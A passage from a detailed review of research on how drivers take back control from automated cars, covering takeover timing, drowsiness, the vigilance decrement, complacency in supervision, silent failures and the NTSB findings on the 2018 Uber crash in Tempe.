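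An extra 8 or 9 cm is not dangerous in itself, since a motorway lane leaves most of a metre on each side of a car, but it does show that drivers can have both hands on the wheel without being in full control. The drivers' own impressions of how distracting a task was were a poor guide to their lane keeping. They rated writing emails as the most distracting of the three tasks, yet the email writers kept to the lane about as well as drivers with no task.

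This emphasis on thinking seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' pooled finding that holding a device slows drivers more than a mentally demanding task does. In the second experiment, the fixed touchscreen explains much of the difference, because drivers using it had nothing to put down and so had less physical delay.

Drivers with no task also took over earlier when their lane was about to end. The car slowed to 80 km/h about a kilometre before the lane ended, well before it issued a request. Of the drivers with no task, 36 per cent took over before the request, compared with 11 per cent of the email writers, 5 per cent of the video watchers and none of the news readers. On average, drivers with no task took over 414 metres before the lane ended, and news readers took over 154 metres before. Takeover times don't show this benefit, because drivers who act before the request have no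 response time to measure.

But a driver who only watches may still perform worse than one who has been driving. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, describes a 2015 simulator experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle. After brief automated periods, drivers responded later and more aggressively than in manual driving, whether or not they had been doing another task. Those who had been watching the road swerved less sharply than those who had not. This suggests that the rough driving in Gold's experiment, which combined automation with a visual task, had more than one cause.

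### How long steering takes to settle

In *Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control from a highly automated vehicle* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues at the University of Leeds observed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They had 46 people complete several drives on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h), and analysed data from 37 of the people. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so people could learn when to expect it. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds.

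Merat and colleagues divided the minute after the first handover into 5-second intervals. For about 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car wove very little. Weaving and corrections then increased sharply and steadied only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at this speed has travelled more than a kilometre.

Merat and colleagues interpret the low weaving at the start as a sign that the drivers had not yet really begun to steer. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane on a gently curving road, so it took a while to drift. An experimenter who measured lane keeping for only the first 10 seconds would have rated these drivers highly.

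Drivers who had been looking away also had a less steady gaze. They took 15 to 20 seconds to start looking consistently at the centre of the road, and their gaze then wandered again until about 40 seconds after the handover. After the predictable handovers, gaze was fairly stable throughout. Merat and her colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the handover, although the difference in weaving between the two drives was not statistically significant.

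The steering corrections are harder to interpret. Drivers made more of them after the predictable handovers. The researchers treat this as a sign of better control, but they also treat the fall in corrections over time as a sign that control had settled. Frequent corrections could mean that a driver is attentive or that the driver is struggling to steer steadily.

The Leeds study compared two kinds of handover, with no matching minute from people who had driven manually throughout. The 35 to 40 seconds therefore do not measure the extra time that automation adds. They also do not show that every driver is unsafe for that long, because there was no hazard during the minute the researchers analysed.

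A smaller experiment at the University of Nottingham, with Jaguar Land Rover, found a different pattern. Pampel and colleagues put 16 drivers in a simulated traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h). The car gave either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before it handed over, and the driver could not take control any sooner. In half of the drives, participants played Tetris on a tablet until the handover.

When drivers had not been playing the game, their lane position was least steady in the first 5 seconds, then improved. With 5 seconds' notice, it took up to 25 seconds to settle. When they had been playing, their lane position was not clearly unsteady at the start, so it did not clearly improve over the minute. The researchers suggest that the game kept people more alert. Alternatively, drivers without the game may have turned the wheel early to try to switch the automation off, which made the car unsteady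 at the start.

The longer notice mainly helped drivers plan. The traffic cleared just before the handover, and people with 50 seconds' notice sped up sooner. They averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph for those with less notice. Neither their average lane keeping over that minute nor their visual scanning was measurably better, but an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest difference.

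Zeeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Damböck and colleagues (2012) in which drivers given 6 to 8 seconds to take over drove no differently from manual drivers. The time drivers need to settle probably depends on the speed, the road, the warning and how driving is measured, so the Leeds figure of 40 seconds is probably not a general constant.

### Driving before checking the traffic

A driver can also take control before knowing what is around the car. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. One group drove manually, one watched the automation, one read on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. Each person faced five motorway situations, in drives of about five minutes. The automated car travelled at 120 km/h and kept driving after the takeover request until the driver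 switched the automation off. If the driver had not done so within 10 seconds, the car stopped.

The researchers reported how long it took for 90 per cent of the Tetris players to complete each step.

| Step after the takeover request | Time for 90 per cent of Tetris players |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
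| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers were therefore in charge of the car for several seconds before they checked the traffic behind or their own speed. These checks came up to 5 seconds later than in the manual group. By subtraction, at least 7 seconds passed before 90 per cent of the manual drivers had made them, so automation accounts for only part of the delay.

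Drivers look in the mirror sooner when they need to. According to Lu and colleagues (2017), the drivers in Gold's experiment, who had a crash ahead of them, looked about 3 seconds after the request, on average. An average is also bound to be shorter than the time 90 per cent of people need to respond.

The late checks in Braunschweig did not lead to measurably worse driving. When something critical happened just after the request, drivers in the automated groups braked no later than manual drivers and kept no less distance from the vehicle in front. The most distracted drivers drove a little more slowly, which the researchers interpret as caution. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but crashes and near-crashes were about as common in the manual group.

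Kuehn and colleagues recommend a takeover period of more than 8 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 267 metres in 8 seconds. The recommendation is based on when 90 per cent of drivers had switched the automation off, so it leaves out one driver in ten. It also does not allow for the 12 to 15 seconds that the researchers associate with understanding the traffic. In some cases the simulated car had to stop by itself because even 10 seconds were not enough.

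### Awareness and spare capacity

Knowing what is happening may not be enough if the situation demands more than the driver can manage. The 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues separates situation awareness from what they call spare capacity:

spare capacity = the driver's capability − the demands of the task

In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times, which gave 466 usable takeovers. The car drove at up to 100 km/h and asked the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would have reached a collision ahead. The researchers varied the difficulty of a memory task and the amount of traffic, from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre. They asked drivers to rate their awareness, their capability and the demands of the situation, and combined the ratings with eye-tracking data.

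A machine-learning model predicted each driver's performance, first from characteristics such as age and driving experience, and then with measures of situation awareness and spare capacity added. Situation awareness improved the predictions of quick reactions, reducing the typical error by about 9 per cent for the first button press and 10 per cent for the first look at the road. Spare capacity made no significant difference to either. For the first conscious steering or braking input, spare capacity reduced the error by 12 per cent and situation awareness reduced it by 6 per cent.

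Spare capacity also influenced overall takeover quality more, in both the drivers' ratings and the recorded driving. An alert driver may look up promptly and still drive badly, for instance because the gap in the next lane is hard to judge while braking. This fits Zeeb's second experiment, in which reading the news impaired lane keeping but did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel.

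The link with the drivers' ratings needs some caution because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. A fright during the takeover might lead a driver to report both low capability and high risk, so one rating could predict the other well without explaining it.

A car that predicted how long each driver would need, as has been proposed, would have to add a sizeable margin to its prediction. Even the best model's predictions of takeover time had a typical error of 1.12 seconds, and it used some information that a car would not have at the moment of the request, including the drivers' later ratings.

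### Takeovers after long automated rides

The Delft drivers had ridden for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, and the Braunschweig drivers for about five minutes. Owners are likely to use a motorway system for much longer at a time. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of duration in their 2019 meta-analysis because studies rarely reported it.

*Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), a French experiment, provides the clearest evidence that long automated periods affect takeovers. It compared takeovers after about an hour of automated driving with takeovers after a shorter period. Participants watched a film of their choice throughout, so the kind of task stayed the same.

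Jarosch and colleagues' review summarises three other experiments that each kept the length of the ride constant and varied what people did. Schömig and colleagues (2015) compared a quiz, no task and manual driving over 15 minutes. Oliver Jarosch, the review's first author, ran the other two with different colleagues. In both, some drivers did an engaging quiz and others did a monotonous monitoring task until a critical takeover. The ride lasted 25 minutes in the first experiment and 50 minutes without interruption in the second.

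| Experiment | Comparison | What was worse | What did not differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schömig, 15 minutes | Quiz, no task or manual driving | More drowsiness with no task and in manual driving | Takeover quality |
| Jarosch, 25 minutes | Quiz or monotonous task | Nothing measurable | Takeover time, braking and steering |
| Jarosch, 50 minutes | Quiz or monotonous task | With the monotonous task, eyes on the road 0.33 s later and first braking 0.62 s later | Too few collisions to tell (4 with the monotonous task, 2 with the quiz) |
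| Bourrelly, about an hour | Long or shorter automated period, with a film | After the long period, slower reactions, sharper avoiding manoeuvres and more drowsiness | No exception in the summary of results |

Only the French experiment compared rides of different lengths. Jarosch's two experiments had separate rides and results, so a significant difference in one but not the other doesn't prove that the effect grew with time, or that performance begins to fall somewhere between 25 and 50 minutes.

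The 50-minute experiment still gives evidence about the cause. Both groups had ridden for equally long, but the quiz group first braked after 1.71 seconds and the other group after 2.33. At 120 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in that extra time. The length of the ride alone cannot explain this difference. It may have slowed both groups, but testing that would require a group that took over after a short ride.

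Other researchers have asked the same question directly. Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *How the Duration of Automated Driving Influences Take-Over Performance and Gaze Behavior*, treated duration as a factor in its own right. Jarosch and Bengler (2019) put the difficulty of separating the causes into the title of their paper, *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task?*

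In *Automation Aftereffects*, a test-track study by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 17 people followed another car towards a roadworks zone four times, twice driving manually, once after a short automated period and once after a long one. All 17 switched the automation off on both automated runs. This is reassuring about outright failures to respond, but at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only failure rates above about 16 per cent. The takeover request came before the car in front moved aside to reveal the roadworks, so drivers had some warning before they could see them.

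### Boredom, drowsiness and other tasks

Drowsiness can develop quickly, with or without automation. In Schömig's experiment, it clearly increased within 15 minutes among people with no task and among those driving manually, but the quiz kept it low. Takeover quality did not differ, which suggests that drivers can become noticeably drowsier before their driving suffers, at least once a request has roused them.

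Kuehn and colleagues reported early results from a second experiment, on long rides and lack of sleep. Drivers without another task could not stay alert to their surroundings during long automated periods. Rested drivers had this problem too, but it was especially severe in people short of sleep. The finding matters most for Level 2 drivers, who have to watch the road and may not take up another task.

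Young and Stanton (2002) proposed one explanation, the malleable attentional resources theory. They argue that a person's capacity for attention shrinks temporarily when there is little to do. A driver who has been idle may then be unable to meet a sudden demand that they could have managed during ordinary driving. The theory would explain why Pampel's drivers steered more steadily after playing Tetris. It also fits a simulator experiment by Neubauer and colleagues (2012), in which using a phone delayed braking during manual driving but led to faster braking during automated driving.

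Not every task keeps people alert, though. Bourrelly's participants chose their own films and still became drowsy over an hour. A quiz requires regular answers, whereas a film keeps playing even if the viewer is half asleep. That difference may matter more than how much people enjoy the task, but none of these experiments compared a quiz with a film on the same long ride.

An absorbing task can also be hard to stop. Wandtner and colleagues paid drivers for each text they finished. They issued takeover requests 8 seconds before a sharp bend, when drivers had only a few characters left to type. Drivers kept typing about 70 per cent of the texts and steered with one hand, which made their lane keeping worse. In another experiment, the same researchers blanked the screen when the request came, and drivers reacted faster. Carmakers can blank a built-in screen more easily than a driver's own phone.

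Long rides also give people time to get into awkward positions. Marberger and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in a car that appeared to drive itself. Drivers who were turned round to search through a bag on the back seat took an average of 5.1 seconds to take over, compared with roughly 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who were not. The delay came from their posture at the moment of the request, so it could happen as easily after two minutes as after an hour, although people may be more likely to reach into the back on a longer journey.

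### Sleep and the loss of driving skill

A drowsy driver may still have some idea of the road and the traffic, but one who has fallen asleep has to wake up, remember that the car is driving itself, and take in the situation from scratch. People are also often groggy and slow for some time after waking, a state known as sleep inertia.

None of the experiments above woke a sleeping driver, so their delays can't be used to estimate how long a woken driver would need to take over. The pooled figure of 1.19 extra seconds for people with closed eyes can't be used either, because those people were awake. Sleep inertia could affect driving for some time after the first input, so a test would have to follow drivers well beyond that point. Without such evidence, the fact that drowsy drivers usually respond doesn't justify letting a Level 3 driver sleep.

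Experiments that last an afternoon also can't show whether people lose their driving skill over months or years of automation. Pampel and colleagues expect that as people drive less, more drivers will be inexperienced and tend to scan the road less efficiently. They studied only experienced, active drivers, and warn that the benefits they found from playing a game may not apply to novices.

Experience with automation may partly offset the loss of practice. In a 2014 experiment by Larsson and colleagues, cited by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers experienced with adaptive cruise control braked sooner in an unexpected situation than drivers new to it. In Zeeb's second experiment, the effect of practice on response times also depended on whether drivers had used such systems before. A long-time owner could therefore get better at recognising a takeover request but worse at the driving that follows.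 Researchers would have to test the same owners repeatedly over several years to find out which effect matters more.

### What the evidence on long rides supports

Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short automated periods instead of one long one. Their results suggest that an hour of unbroken automation is worse than a shorter period, but don't establish the best interval. But dividing an hour into six 10-minute periods would mean six handovers, each followed by a period of unsettled steering. Merat and her colleagues found that people handled regular handovers better than ones triggered by inattention, but did not consider regular switching a practical way to keep drivers involved.

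Long automated periods can make takeovers worse, but the evidence doesn't show that drivers generally get worse the longer the car drives. After about an hour, people watching a film reacted later and avoided obstacles more sharply than after a shorter ride. After 50 minutes, people doing a monotonous task looked up and braked later than people doing a quiz. At 15 and 25 minutes, some drivers were drowsier, but their takeovers were not measurably worse. All of these drivers were awake volunteers in simulators who received a takeover request.

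## Whether drivers notice a failure that comes without a warning

Drivers who get no takeover request sometimes fail to act even when they can see the hazard. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 people supervising an automated car hit an obstacle in their lane, though nearly all of them had their eyes on the road. In simulators, people watching for hazards miss more of them as the drive goes on, and this can begin within the first 20 minutes.

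### A harder task than answering an alert

A driver who receives a takeover request learns that something is wrong and that they now have to deal with it. Without a request, the driver has to work out both. Spotting the hazard may not be enough, because a car that is about to brake for a stationary vehicle looks the same from the driver's seat as one that has failed to detect it, until the car passes the point where it should have started braking.

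Waiting for that point uses up most of the available time. For a driver who then has to stop the car, the time left is

time left = v / 2a₁ − v / 2a₂

where v is the speed, a₁ is the deceleration the automation normally uses and a₂ is the hardest braking the driver can manage. Suppose these are 3 and 7 metres per second squared. At 70 km/h, the automation would normally start braking 63 metres from the obstacle, and the driver's last chance to stop comes at 27 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in about 1.9 seconds. In that time the driver has to realise that the car isn't slowing and press the pedal.

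The main risk when a failure comes without a warning is that some drivers don't respond at all. In Zhang and colleagues' pooled results, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds sooner with a takeover request, but that figure leaves out drivers who never responded.

### How reliability can make people worse monitors

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The classic source is the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 work. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, cites it for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it.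 But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't check it properly if it has worked for a long time.

Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. A computer may weigh too much information too quickly for a person to follow, so the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

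Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch an automated system's mistakes. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

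After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whatever the reliability. Parasuraman and his colleagues called the poor monitoring "complacency". They mainly compared constant with variable reliability, so their result doesn't by itself show that people monitor a better system less well. A 2013 review by Onnasch and colleagues, covering 18 studies, supports that claim more strongly. It found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at recovering when something went wrong.

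A simple model shows why less monitoring can be a sensible response to a reliable system. Suppose a person checks the system every T seconds. Each check costs c, in effort or in time taken from other tasks. Failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per second, and every second of delay in noticing one costs k. The average delay is T/2, so

cost per second = c/T + λkT/2

which is lowest when

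T = √(2c / λk)

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times longer, so the person takes 10 times as long, on average, to notice a failure. The total harm from late detection still falls to a tenth of what it was. A more reliable system can therefore be safer overall even if the person monitoring it notices failures more slowly.

The model doesn't hold for a car, for two reasons. First, the harm doesn't rise steadily with delay, because a driver who looks up late may be fine if the road is clear but may crash if the car is a second from an obstacle. Second, the driver doesn't know λ, the failure rate. A car that fails once every 10 hours has a 95 per cent chance of getting through its first half-hour without a failure, and one that fails once every 1,000 hours is almost certain to, so a driver can tell very little from half an hour of faultless driving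 about which kind of car it is.

There are thus two possible reasons for poor monitoring. One is a lapse of attention, in which the person means to watch but cannot keep it up. Lapses should become more common over time even when the person has nothing else to do. The other is a reasonable allocation of effort, in which the person has learned that checking seldom reveals a problem and uses the time for something else. How much the person checks should then depend on how reliable the system seems and on what else needs doing. Parasuraman's result fits the allocation of effort better, because people monitored well when they had no competing task.

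Professional training doesn't remove the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it.

### Hazard detection over a 40-minute drive

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested for the vigilance decrement in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the car drove. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. Participants also described the task as demanding and stressful.

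In a follow-up with 60 people, the same researchers tested whether drivers miss hazards because they have too much to do or too little. The car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) on a straight road in fog and passed a vehicle waiting at a junction every 2 or 4 seconds. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each vehicle was visible for a third of a second.

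Drivers' detection of hazards fell mainly between the first and second 10 minutes. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports a decline of up to 21 per cent over the drive. Drivers missed more hazards when vehicles appeared every 2 seconds, and when they could not predict which side of the road the next vehicle would be on. Greenlee and colleagues took this as evidence that monitoring overloads drivers and exhausts their attention.

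*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) instead attributes vigilance decrements in partially automated driving to monotony and too little to do. The disagreement matters because overloaded drivers need a lighter task, while underloaded drivers may need an extra one. Greenlee's task was bound to favour the overload explanation because it required a fine judgement every 2 seconds, which few motorway drivers have to make. The underload explanation fits the long simulator rides described earlier, in which people given a quiz stayed more alert than those given a monotonous task or none.

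Some of the decline may have occurred because participants became more reluctant to press the button, rather than less attentive. In the follow-up's practice drive, 10 per cent of the waiting vehicles were dangerous, compared with 5.3 per cent in the main drive, so participants may have learned that danger was rarer than they had expected. False alarms also became less common as the drive went on, which is consistent with this explanation.

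In a statement from Rice University (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that "this research clearly shows that is not happening". The study found that detection fell over time in this task, but it had no manual driving group for comparison, and manual drivers might also have missed more as time passed. The *Preface to the Special Issue* on driver monitoring systems summarises a study that made this comparison with four real cars, a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. The vigilance decrement was larger at Level 2 than in manual driving and varied considerably between the cars.

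Sleepiness may explain part of that difference. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising with manual driving in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. Supervising made them feel sleepier, and they had slower reactions, more attentional failures and more involuntary transitions into sleep.

How soon the decline starts in ordinary use is less certain. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes within simulated drives of 10 minutes, but says they might take longer to appear in a real car. Its participants were university students and research staff.

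### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Greenlee's participants knew that hazards were coming and that the car would not deal with them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when drivers supervise a car that seems able to handle everything. The 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but not on automation. Each sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car around the AstaZero test track in Sweden, at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver rode in the back.

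After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The driver then had about 3 seconds to react, with no warning from the automated car. The obstacle had also been briefly visible more than 10 seconds earlier, as the road came over a crest.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car, which then braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six steered, and only one did so before the car started braking. During the half-hour, more than a third had looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over 8 seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the car reached the obstacle.

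For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. The researchers gave them fuller instructions and reminded them if they looked away too long. Half of those who had attended a class on the system's limits also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
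| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Overall, 28 per cent of the 76 drivers crashed. With a sample of this size, the true rate for drivers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel in the run-up to the crash. Victor and colleagues attribute most of the crashes to drivers expecting the car to act. One driver said afterwards that they did nothing "because I trusted the car". In the experiment with the class, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

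Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of these 76 drivers and timed each step of the response. They also compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. The table gives the median time before the car reached the obstacle and leaves out four drivers with middling trust.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
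|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| First steering | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, more than 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle. Drivers with high trust began to steer about 0.8 seconds later than the other group, when the car was about 16 metres closer to the obstacle. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

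Mackworth and Greenlee studied whether people detect a signal. The main finding Victor's test-track study adds is that many drivers detected that something was happening but did not think they had to act. A driver who watches the road as instructed can therefore still be no use as a fallback if they don't expect to have to act.

Lapses of attention and misplaced trust may both have contributed to these crashes. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed the obstacle when it first came into view, although they were looking towards it.

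The trust ratings also have a weakness, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has a reason to say they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. The danger was also not very real. Drivers knew they were in an experiment, there was no other traffic, and some said hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual had deliberately chosen not to intervene. A stationary car on a public road might have alarmed them more.

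Other experiments have found the same delay without relying on what drivers say about trust. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which failed without a warning, braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew that their system never brakes for the vehicle ahead.

In 2026, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator, by day and after dark. Lighting affected when drivers first detected hazards, but not how they responded. Automation did affect their response. Most people acted early when driving manually, but at Level 2 they tended to wait until they had to react. This is consistent with Victor's results, and here too the drivers had seen the hazard.

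*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) describes an older experiment that seems to contradict the concern about looking away. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths before they saw a road scene, then pressed a button if it contained a hazard. The time they had spent looking away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly. However, they knew that their job was to report hazards, so the experiment did not test whether they would have relied on the car to deal with one.

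### When the car drifts out of its lane

In a silent failure, part of the system stops working and the driver gets no alert. A car that misses an obstacle has not necessarily failed in this way, because it may be working as designed, within limits that the manual describes. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, studied silent failures in the University of Leeds simulator.

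Thirty people each experienced 12 failures at 70 mph (113 km/h). Each time, the automation switched off and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to leave its path very gradually. The car issued no takeover request, but a dashboard display showed that the automation was off. In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

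The 30 drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures. That is far better than on the Swedish track, but these drivers had read beforehand that the automation would fail and that they should then resume control. Failures came every one to three minutes, and drivers got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds at the first failure of a set to 1.57 seconds at the third. A drifting car also becomes easier to notice the further it drifts, whereas a driver approaching an obstacle has to notice the failure before the impact.

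Some of these takeovers were too late to keep the car in its lane. The centre of the car crossed into the next lane in 50 of 356 usable cases, 35 of them during the touchscreen task. This happened in roughly one in five automation failures with the touchscreen task and one in 12 without it. Drivers noticed failures sooner on bends than on straight roads but left their lane more often on bends.

Louw and colleagues conclude that the touchscreen task slowed drivers' responses, but their text gives a mean takeover time of 1.49 seconds for the touchscreen drive and 2.18 seconds for the other. The two times were probably swapped, since the lane departures support the conclusion. No group in the experiment received an alert, so it cannot show how much time a takeover request would have saved.

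Researchers need to know how the outcome changes with the speed of the drift, since 0.2 degrees is only one case. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and tests steering responses over a wide range of these times. It also notes that reliable measurements require repeated failures, which give participants practice.

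### Reminders, training and hands on the wheel

Attention reminders are good at keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, Victor's drivers looked at the road 76 per cent of the time without reminders and 93 per cent with them. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. Such reminders might help someone like the Tempe operator, who was looking at a phone, but they don't help a driver who is looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to steer around it.

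Taking a class made little difference compared with only reading a manual. The half-hour class included a video explaining that the car did not detect obstacles in the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Between a day and two weeks later, 16 of the 60 drivers who took the class hit an obstacle, compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read a manual. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of smooth driving can override what drivers learned in class.

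The effect of keeping hands on the wheel seems to depend on the failure. Drivers who were required to do so did not steer around the obstacle any sooner, and 9 of 30 crashed, compared with 7 of 30 who had the same training without the requirement. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 16 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to about 29 more.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel may be more useful when the car drifts than when it carries on towards an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored attention reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them then responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without a warning. A driver holding the wheel may correct a wrong movement by reflex, but has no such physical cue when the car keeps to its course.

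Experiencing one failure doesn't necessarily prepare people for a different one. In Victor's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the 16 drivers reached the garbage bag, and six of them did nothing about it. Five of the 16 still hit the bag. Bainbridge also warned that if designers make a system fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, the operators won't trust it.

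*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes another remedy, returning control to the operator from time to time. This gives people practice and a reason to stay involved. In a car, however, each extra handover brings another period of unsettled steering.

Changing how the car behaves may help more than trying to change how drivers behave. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often and trust the system less if it kept to its lane less precisely. That might improve supervision, but only by making the automation worse. They also expect a warning would prompt drivers to act sooner. But a car can only warn of an obstacle it has detected, and it could then start braking as well.

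According to Victor and colleagues, automation must either not rely on the driver or be designed to make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control at all times. Bainbridge was stricter about failures that develop within a few seconds and give no earlier sign, writing that they need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the system.

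## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before it. For most of that time, its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Unlike the failures staged in experiments, this one happened on a public road, and the car recorded both what its software calculated and where its operator was looking.

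The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report in November 2019. Its figures replace those in the preliminary report and the first news stories, some of which still circulate. For example, Tempe police said Vasquez looked up 0.5 seconds before the crash (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving*), but the NTSB puts it at about 1 second.

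Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

### The last ten seconds

The table combines the software's records with the video of the operator.

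| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 s | 35.1 mph | Speeds up because the speed limit has risen | |
| About 6 s | 44 mph | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects Herzberg: vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar detects her: unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
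| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
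| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency; holds back braking, no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | 43 mph | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Switches off | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | | Brakes |

The car had begun to slow before the alert because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

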